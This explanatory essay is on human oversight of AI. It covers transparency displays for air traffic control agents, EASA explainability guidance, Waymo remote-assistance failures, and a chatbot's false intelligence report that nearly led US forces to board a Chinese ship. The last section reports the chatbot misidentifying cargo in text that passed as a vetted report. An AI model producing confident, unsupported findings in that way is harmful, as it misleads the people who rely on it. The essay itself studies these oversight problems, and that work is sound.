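Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training materials. A decision tree applies one set of rules to keep aircraft apart and another to shorten routes and reduce the time spent below cruising altitude. Hawk works out one clearance at a time and does not plan beyond it.

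Falcon describes each aircraft's route as a series of points, each with a height. It generates many variations of these routes, scores them for safety and efficiency, and bases the next batch on the best ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon searches for its most efficient route and identifies the other aircraft that this route affects. It then adds the aircraft that those aircraft affect, and optimises all the routes together.

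The developers wrote Hawk's rules and set the goals of Falcon's search. Neither agent was trained on data, so any difficulty in understanding them comes from the complexity of their calculations.

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports what controllers said as they thought aloud while watching both agents run a simulated sector. For a selected aircraft, the display drew coloured circles around the other aircraft that constrained its path. With Falcon, it also drew the planned routes as lines. A scrolling list in the corner showed the latest clearances. The findings are preliminary. The paper does not give the number of controllers or measure how well they understood the agents.

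### A 12-knot catch-up

The circles let the controllers check whether an agent was responding to the right traffic. In one exercise, Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and said that TomJet had never really mattered.

A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so the gap between two aircraft closing at 12 knots shrinks by a mile every five minutes. Starting 8 miles apart, they would reach the 5-mile limit in 15 minutes. By then each would have flown more than 100 miles at a typical cruising speed, and might have left the sector. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 450 knots each would close the same 3 miles in 12 seconds.

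The controllers did not need to know anything about Hawk's decision tree to find this mistake. They could see from the circle which aircraft Hawk had counted, and they knew from experience that it should not have. They also identified that Hawk was generally too cautious when one aircraft gained slowly on another, which would help them predict what it would do the next time this happened.

### The clearance that never came

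Even if an agent picks out the right aircraft, its clearances may not make sense. The controllers generally found Hawk's clearances easy to understand, but they were baffled when it kept an aircraft called AKK8 on an assigned heading. A competent controller would have let the aircraft return to its own navigation.

Here the display gave the controllers little help, because a list of clearances doesn't show the ones Hawk has failed to issue. Designers could add the condition that must be met before Hawk releases an aircraft, such as another aircraft having passed. Controllers could then see whether the condition is unreasonable or whether Hawk has no suitable rule.

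The controllers appreciated that Falcon displayed a complete plan for every aircraft, but they found its behaviour harder to interpret. One said of its display, "it is a lot to interpret". This is partly because Falcon plans all the routes together. Suppose it turns aircraft A for no obvious reason. The direct route would have brought A close to B, and B cannot move out of the way because of C, which A never comes near. The display may correctly circle both B and C, but the controller still has to work out how they are connected. If Falcon plans six aircraft together, there are 15 pairs to consider.

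Falcon's methods are also less familiar. Carvell and colleagues write that it tends to seek highly optimised paths, which makes its behaviour less ordered and repeatable. Controllers who recognise a standard technique can guess the next step from the first, but seeing a plan that is best only for one arrangement of traffic does little to help them predict the plan for another. Showing them more of an agent's plan therefore doesn't necessarily make the agent easier to predict.

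### More trust or better trust?

Seeing how the agents worked did not always make the controllers trust them more. One controller described building up "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people decide whether an agent deserves trust, but does not guarantee that they will trust it. Controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not work to their standards.

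This is a better result than in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, where explanations made people follow a model more often without making them more accurate. But it does not show that the controllers' trust became more accurate. Suppose that without a display, controllers would accept 90 of 100 good clearances and 60 of 100 bad ones. A display that raised these figures to 95 and 65 would increase trust without making it more accurate, whereas one that left the first at 90 and cut the second to 30 would make it more accurate. The study cannot distinguish between these outcomes because it did not compare the controllers' decisions on individual clearances, with and without the display, against an independent judgement of each clearance.

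There is some independent evidence that the controllers were right to be sceptical. Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on exercises that NATS uses to examine trainees. Instructors watched three half-hour simulations per agent and wrote reports, from which an assessor decided the final grades:

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
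| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent let aircraft come too close, but both failed on safety because they did not always ensure separation. The comments on Hawk listed six such failures and one unsafe clearance. Hawk could thus be too cautious about one pair of aircraft and not cautious enough about another, so a controller could not correct for its faults just by trusting it a little more or less overall.

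The instructors' judgement seems fairly reliable. At least seven of them independently marked each of 19 exercises, some run by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's *W*), and they were as consistent about the agents as about the trainees. But instructors and working controllers have learned the same standards, and both might undervalue safe but unfamiliar solutions.

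The written comments also helped the developers. After the first test, the assessor noted that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider traffic picture. The developers changed its rules to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the next assessor's report described Hawk doing both. Falcon earned its one satisfactory grade because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint that every plan must meet. A controller who knew this could expect Falcon to sacrifice efficiency rather than miss an exit height.

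### Other ways to show a plan

Circles and lines suit Hawk and Falcon because both agents calculate which aircraft affect a decision. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily do this. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained one to steer a single simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, they calculated how much the agent's estimate of its future reward would change if each input changed slightly, and drew the results as bars. The bars for the zone's position were the longest when the aircraft was near the zone, and the bar for the distance to the target became the longest later.

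These bars are easy to read but may be misleading. The zone apparently stayed in the same place throughout, so the agent could not learn how a different position should affect its choices. Its sensitivity to the zone's position may therefore mean little. Even a reliable bar would not show a controller which way the aircraft was about to turn.

Other proposals explain the agent's decisions in words. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues imagine a system that proposes a new route and explains that unexpected winds have created a 92% chance of conflict in seven minutes, which the new route would cut to under 1% while using 3% more fuel. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the situation that would have led to a different decision. For example, an agent might explain that it turned aircraft A because of aircraft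 B, and would have left A alone if B had been 1,000 feet higher.

| Display | What the controller can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Circles around relevant aircraft | Whether the agent counted the right traffic | How much each aircraft mattered |
| Lines for planned routes | Where the plan might go wrong later | Why the agent rejected a simpler plan |
| Bars for each input | Little, without knowing the model | What the agent will do next |
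| Sentence with probabilities | The stated cause | Whether the probabilities are accurate |
| Counterfactual | Whether the trigger was reasonable | Other changes that would also have mattered |

### Taking over

Procter's study did not test the hardest part of the job, because the controllers only watched a simulation. They were not responsible for the traffic and did not have to take over from a failed agent. The researchers had encouraged them to comment on how well the display helped them understand the agents, and talking about what they saw probably kept them attentive. The nursing students also had highlighted data to check, but they followed a misleading red bar when they had patients to assess. A controller who has watched a mostly reliable agent for hours may check its circles less carefully than one taking part in a study of them.

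Suppose an agent stops working when two aircraft at the same altitude are 30 miles apart and approaching head-on at 450 knots each. They will reach the 5-mile separation limit in 100 seconds. If the radio call and the pilot's reply take 15 seconds and a climb of 1,000 feet takes 40, the controller has 45 seconds to notice the failure, find the conflict and choose a solution. A controller who had been directing the traffic by hand would probably know about the pair already, but one who had only been monitoring might have to search the whole sector.

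Ensured separation, in which an agent's clearances keep aircraft apart without further instructions, also lets a controller take over without an immediate deadline. If the agent fails while separation still depends on a later clearance, the controller has to issue that clearance in time. The fault that instructors found in both Hawk and Falcon would therefore make a sudden takeover more dangerous. A plan display could help by marking the clearances that separation still depends on.

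Researchers could test this without risk to anyone. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a version of the simulation in which controllers can question an agent, intervene and replay what happened. An experimenter could stop the agent without warning and measure how long controllers took to issue the first correct clearance, with and without the display. The comparison would also show whether the display distracted controllers, a risk raised in the case study of the imagined trial, where reading explanations competes with monitoring the traffic.

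Project Bluebird's next planned step is a 2026 experiment in which an agent receives live information about real aircraft, Aerospace America reports. As long as the agent only shadows the traffic, the experiment can show how good its plans are, but not how well a controller would recover if the agent failed.

### What European regulators ask of explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Proposed Issue 03, the newest in its series of concept papers on AI, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

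In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out four levels of AI. It asks that the level of explanation be "fit for the safety and operational context", so what an explanation has to achieve depends on who is acting. The last column below is an inference from each role, not EASA's wording:

| Level | What the AI does | What an explanation is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
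| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Helping developers and auditors check it |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Letting the person judge advice before acting on it |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Showing the overseer what is coming in time to stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Helping remote supervisors and later investigators |

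EASA adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation exists, because a display that works well in light traffic may be useless to a controller with 45 seconds to act.

None of this is settled regulation yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations.

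### How the UK project proposes to comply

The Civil Aviation Authority, not EASA, regulates UK aviation, but Project Bluebird expects their guidance to be similar. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out an assurance case for the digital twin. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a general claim into smaller ones and names the evidence each would need. One claim in this case is that the AI agents can explain their plans accurately enough.

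To support this claim, they match features of the simulation to objectives in EASA's previous concept paper, Issue 02, which covers Levels 1 and 2:

- The display should show an agent's goals, the aircraft that influenced it and its usual way of reasoning, including the trade-offs it makes.
- The amount of detail should suit the user's expertise and the time available. A controller should see which aircraft influenced a decision, not every branch of a decision tree.
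- The system should keep complete records so that people can later find where an agent went wrong.
- Experts should check that the explanations are valid.

The project also intends to turn each agent's plan into flight strips, the notes controllers use to record an aircraft's height and their intentions for it. Controllers would then see the plan in a form they already know how to read.

The weakest part of the proposal is how it would check validity. Keane and colleagues expect evidence of validity to come from experts' assessments of the agents' planning, where experts can judge whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would have considered relevant. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, because a learned agent could circle the aircraft an expert expects even though a different one influenced its decision.

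Researchers could use the digital twin to run a better test. They could replay a situation without one of the circled aircraft, then without one the agent had not circled, and see whether its clearance changed. If removing the uncircled aircraft changed the clearance, the display would have left out something that affected the decision. One such test would not be conclusive, because two aircraft can each be enough to cause the same turn, so removing only one may change nothing. Many replays would give a fair picture.

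Keane and colleagues' case concerns the twin's accuracy as a simulation, so it excludes safety and much of EASA's guidance on explainability, which they would add in an extended version. They do not claim that the twin has already met its standards. They place the project's agents between Levels 2 and 3, where a person may have to override an action that an agent has already begun.

### One system or a human monitor?

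The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to any planning by levels of automation. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) argues that scales of automation treat people and machines as separate and end with the person removed. It proposes planning for designers, technology and controllers as one system, in which technology strengthens what controllers can do and controllers stay actively in control.

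The federation bases much of its argument on Hollnagel and Woods and on Bainbridge. Like Bainbridge, it criticises leaving people the tasks that engineers could not automate, which it calls the "left-over" strategy. Designers cannot foresee every situation where a controller will have to step in, so the federation wants controllers involved from the start and an analysis of how a new tool would change their work. It also rejects the choice between blaming a person and blaming a machine, because people design the machines too.

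Controllers have a professional interest in this conclusion, and the guidance asserts without proof that aviation needs them. Its case for keeping them active is stronger than its case against levels. A regulator still has to distinguish a tool that advises from one that acts, and EASA's levels do this even if nobody intends to move from one level to the next.

People who want to shift controllers towards monitoring argue mainly that it would improve capacity and safety. NATS's *Project Bluebird* cites growing demand from more flights and more kinds of aircraft. A European research call published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, suggests that automation could do tedious monitoring very reliably, giving controllers an extra safety net and freeing capacity. Torsi and colleagues describe the controller's future role in European and American modernisation programmes as an "adaptive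 supervisor". In the United States, an FAA AI project aims to ease controllers' workload, but a participant quoted in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) says it does not focus on "safety critical functions".

Controllers need not monitor an AI agent all day if it takes over tasks only when they are likely to be overloaded. Torsi and colleagues describe one such system, CODA, which is under development. It uses traffic data and measurements of a controller's workload, attention and fatigue to predict overload, and takes over some tasks in advance. Early simulations showed lower perceived workload in heavy traffic and faster detection of conflicts, but they do not show how well controllers take tasks back. A controller would also have to keep track of which tasks CODA was performing, much as a pilot has to keep track of an autopilot's mode.

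Using an agent to increase capacity creates a further difficulty. Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft by hand, and an agent allows the sector to hold 25. If the agent fails, the controller cannot manage the traffic alone, however well the display has explained the agent's plan. The air traffic service could limit the sector to 15 aircraft, but then the agent would add no capacity. Alternatively, the service could require clearances that keep all 25 aircraft apart for several minutes after a failure, while neighbouring sectors hold back new arrivals and other controllers come to help.

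## Driverless cars that ask a remote person for help

A controller who supervises an AI agent has to notice when the agent needs help, but a driverless taxi requests help itself. If its software cannot settle something about the road ahead, it sends a question to a person who may be thousands of miles away. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest US operator. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

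### How remote assistance works

The remote assistant answers the car's questions but does not drive it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the assistant sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the feeds. A car that meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones might ask which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the assistant can propose a path.

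The car's software treats the reply as advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that the car can reject a suggestion, and gave the example of a car that delayed taking a proposed route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car has usually resolved its question before the answer arrives. The signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way from Waymo's US centres and 0.25 seconds from those in the Philippines. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering the car, but it matters much less for answering a question about traffic cones.

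Other companies work in a similar way, but Tesla is an exception. It told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote assistants can also drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

### Seconds to take over

Partly automated cars rely instead on the person in the driver's seat. At Level 3, the car drives itself until it reaches the limit of what it can handle, and that person must then take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or looking at something else, and faster if the situation was urgent.

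Some drivers take far longer than average to take back control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people do this in a simulator when there was no emergency. The quickest response took about two seconds and the slowest took 25.7, long enough for a car at 70 miles an hour to travel half a mile.

A driver with both hands on the wheel may still not be in full control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from the automation. Gold, Damböck and colleagues found in *Take over!* (2013) that drivers given five seconds' warning acted sooner than those given seven, but less well.

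A robotaxi can avoid this deadline by stopping while it waits for an answer. The delay then mainly affects the people behind it, who may include an ambulance crew.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

Stopping first also gives the assistant time to answer correctly, but that did not prevent a mistake in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a westbound school bus that stopped in the right-hand lane at about 7:55 on a clear morning to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way on the undivided road.

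1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle had done so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time heading east.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

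There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus, and the NTSB describes only the Waymo car as having stopped first.

The NTSB has established this sequence but not its cause. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No". It also omits what was on the assistant's screen, how long the answer took and what the car's own software had determined about the lights. Shepardson (2026) writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

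In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB is also investigating another Austin case, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

### What each side needed to know

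The assistant probably had the information to answer correctly. Waymo's tools show live video, it was daylight, and the bus was standing still with its arms out. This is inferred from the company's general description, and in this case a camera's view may have been blocked or the picture poor.

The wording of the question may have contributed. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean either that it wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. The question also left out what the car would do next. The wrong "no" sent the empty car past children boarding a bus. An assistant who knew this could happen, and that a wrong "yes" would only keep the car waiting a little longer, would have had good reason to look twice. Waymo also wrote in its letter that it measures assistants on handling time as well as correctness, which could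 encourage quick answers, though nobody has shown that this assistant hurried.

A driverless car's software must determine how much weight to give a remote person's answer. If the person proposes a path, the software can check it against the car's sensors, which can detect a cyclist in the way. If the person describes what the car is facing, the software has less evidence to check the answer against, because it requested help when its own interpretation was uncertain. The ability to reject advice therefore probably protects better against a collision than against a wrong description.

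Even so, the car's first impression was still evidence. Suppose its software had put the chance of active signals at 80%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

**(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%**

These numbers are invented, but a one-in-thirteen chance of illegally passing a school bus would be a good reason to stay put or ask a second person. If the software had started out 99% sure the signals were on, the probability would still be 67% after the answer. A car that simply accepted the answer would drive on in both cases. The Waymo car did drive on, but this does not show which method it used, because its first estimate may have been low.

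Markey's report argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars ignore dangerous advice. It also suggests that the assistant may have lacked a US driving licence or seen an outdated picture, but both explanations are unlikely. Waymo allows only its assistants in the Philippines to work with just a foreign licence, and this assistant was in Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second in the picture hardly matters when the bus is not moving.

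Waymo has pointed out that a car passing a school bus can still detect people and brake for them. That protects a child in view, but drivers have to stop for school buses partly because a child may step out from behind one. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. By Waymo's account, its vehicle detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. The NTSB reports that she had minor injuries and that a remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

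### The recall and what it fixed

Waymo had already recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the company traced the problem to an August 2025 software release. Waymo's cars are programmed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

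Each feature made sense alone, like the rules of Palmer's autopilot, but together they caused the fault. Waymo changed the software so that staying still for a school bus took priority. It installed the change on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions from the fault.

The January incident happened after the repair and involved a different failure. The car stopped, asked a remote assistant and received a wrong answer, so a rule about holding up buses would not have prevented it. Better questions, better-trained assistants or a second opinion might have prevented it.

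The repair may also have been incomplete. Shepardson writes that the Austin school district reported five violations in November 2025, after an earlier update, and that Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

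Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first event in the recall report did not lead to one. Koopman thinks most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, so other cities may have missed similar events. NHTSA's review is supposed to find the causes of the later incidents, which would help distinguish cars that misjudged a bus from cars that followed bad advice.

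### When many cars ask at once

One wrong answer affects one car, but a shortage of people to answer can stop hundreds. The workload of a group of assistants is

**load = requests per minute × minutes per request ÷ number of assistants**

A load of 1 means that everyone is busy all the time. Suppose 30 assistants are qualified to answer a certain kind of question, and each answer takes half a minute on average. Together they can answer 60 requests a minute. A standard queueing model, in which requests arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, gives these results:

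| Requests per minute | Load | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | Almost no waiting |
| 54 | 0.9 | An average wait of about five seconds |
| 90 | 1.5 | The queue grows by 30 cars every minute |

In the last case, 300 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask for help will wait five minutes. Managers get little warning from the waiting time, because it rises by only five seconds as the load climbs from 0.5 to 0.9. If a traffic jam then forms and operators need a minute to assess each crowded junction instead of half a minute, 54 requests a minute produce a load of 1.8.

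Waymo explains in its letter that a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. This precaution works while cars need help at different times, but it becomes a weakness for the fleet if they all have trouble with the same event and need the same few people at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

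829 Waymo cars operated in the area affected by the power outage at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stalled more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

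City emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The average number of requests cannot explain the backlog. Spread evenly over those 11 hours, the 7,000 crossings would have come to about 11 a minute. At that rate, five or six assistants could have kept up even if every car had asked for help and each answer had taken half a minute. Either the peak was far above the average, answers took much longer than usual, or few of the assistants on duty could take these requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, so outsiders cannot tell which it was.

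In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the queue of help requests was overloaded before Waymo described the problem. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a system that handled each request separately might answer a car that could not move until somebody freed the one in front. He also questioned Waymo's claim that its cars have Level 4 automation, which does not need a human to take over. In his view, a car that waits for help in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks must remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

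Waymo now sends its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking remote staff for help. This reduces the staff's workload by removing the human check, so safety depends on how well the cars handle these junctions alone. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for how companies use remote help, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

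### Freeways and the wider safety record

Stopping to wait for an answer is more dangerous on a freeway. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. Only assistants based in the United States may use it, and only in rare cases when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

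Waymo also reported in its letter to Markey that, over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. This is Waymo's own analysis, but it covers a large distance, and a few dozen traffic violations without injuries do not contradict it.

A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on average but worse than them in a particular situation. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Injury figures would not reflect this, because none of the reported school-bus violations injured anyone.

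Neither figure measures how good the assistants' advice is. The useful measure is wrong answers per request, just as Patriot's mistaken shots should be counted per decision. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars receive help, so outsiders can't tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was one in a thousand requests or one in a million.

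## The false AI intelligence report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had wrongly told an intelligence analyst that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The chatbot controlled no aircraft or weapons, but people based an operation on the text it produced.

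### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which draws on CNN, places the analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific. CNN's sources described roughly this sequence:

1. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and named nuclear weapons components.
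3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, which planned to intercept the ship.
5. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the boarding.

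This account rests entirely on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's wording, which attributes the plan to intercept to all four, the armed personnel to two and the aircraft to two. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is one person's judgement of what boarding the ship would have led to.

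No official account confirms or corrects the story. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. Nor could it establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times. Nobody has made public what the manifest said, what the analyst asked or how officials found the mistake. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but CNN's own text credits officials.)

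### What each reader could see

The entries below are a partial reconstruction of who could see what, based on CNN's account. Some are inferences from how such reports are normally passed on.

| Reader | What they had | What they apparently lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Intelligence on the manifest, and the chatbot's answer | A quick way to tell which evidence, if any, supported the answer |
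| Officers who received the report | A finding in the standard format | The fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Boarding party and aircrews | Orders, and probably a short description of the threat | The intelligence behind the description |
| Officials who made the late check | The report, and some way to trace it back | Not known |

The analyst had the best chance of catching the error. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer might not have helped, since a model's explanation can leave out what led to the answer. Checking the manifest and the intercepts would have been better, but it isn't clear whether the analyst had read them. CNN, as quoted by Raw Story, said the chatbot "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". That could mean that the analyst pasted in the secret material, or that the chatbot searched government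 records itself, in which case the analyst may never have seen the records it used.

Officers further along the chain had less information with which to judge the report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. People who read such a product assume that somebody has compared the sources and matched the wording to the strength of the evidence. The US intelligence agencies' analytic standards ask for this, requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. Whether or not those standards applied to this report, a language model can write statements that appear to meet them without anyone having checked the sources or weighed the evidence.

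The format could also make one guess look like two sources in agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 similar ships carries nuclear components, and that a source is 30 times as likely to point to such a cargo when it is there than when it is not. One source raises the chance to about 3%, while two independent sources raise it to about 47%. Intelligence services care about independent confirmation because it makes such a large difference. A report that draws on both public information and intercepts appears to have that confirmation, but if the chatbot supplied the connection between them, the evidence was no better than a single source.

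Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, if contrary evidence was available or there was an obvious check to make. It fits the officers less well, because they seem to have thought they were trusting a colleague, whereas a Patriot crew knew that a computer had produced the symbol on its screen.

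### Time enough to check

A cargo ship moving at 15 knots takes 12 hours to cover 180 nautical miles. The military therefore probably had hours, perhaps days, to look into the claim, though outsiders can't be sure without knowing the ship's position and destination. Officials did finish a check before the boarding, but only after the aircraft had taken off. They could have done it before anyone gave an order.

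No common rule required an earlier check. According to Schuler, CNN found that AI systems and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, aimed to put leading models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel".

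Keating notes that CNN's story leaves unclear how officials found the error. If officers always review the underlying intelligence before an armed boarding, a safeguard worked, though late. But if someone just happened to notice an odd phrase or call the analyst, the next false report might get through.

### Minab and an old database entry

The war had begun with a much worse intelligence failure. On 28 February 2026, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children killed. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were responsible.

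The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence separated the two by 2016, and that satellite images showed a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the coding that Central Command received from the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

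The building was on the list because of a wrong database entry, which was years older than the AI systems used in the war. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the listing would have pointed to that entry. The entry's age would have been more useful to know, and some officials may have known it but skipped rechecking to save time. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, and that officials passed over them for "expediency".

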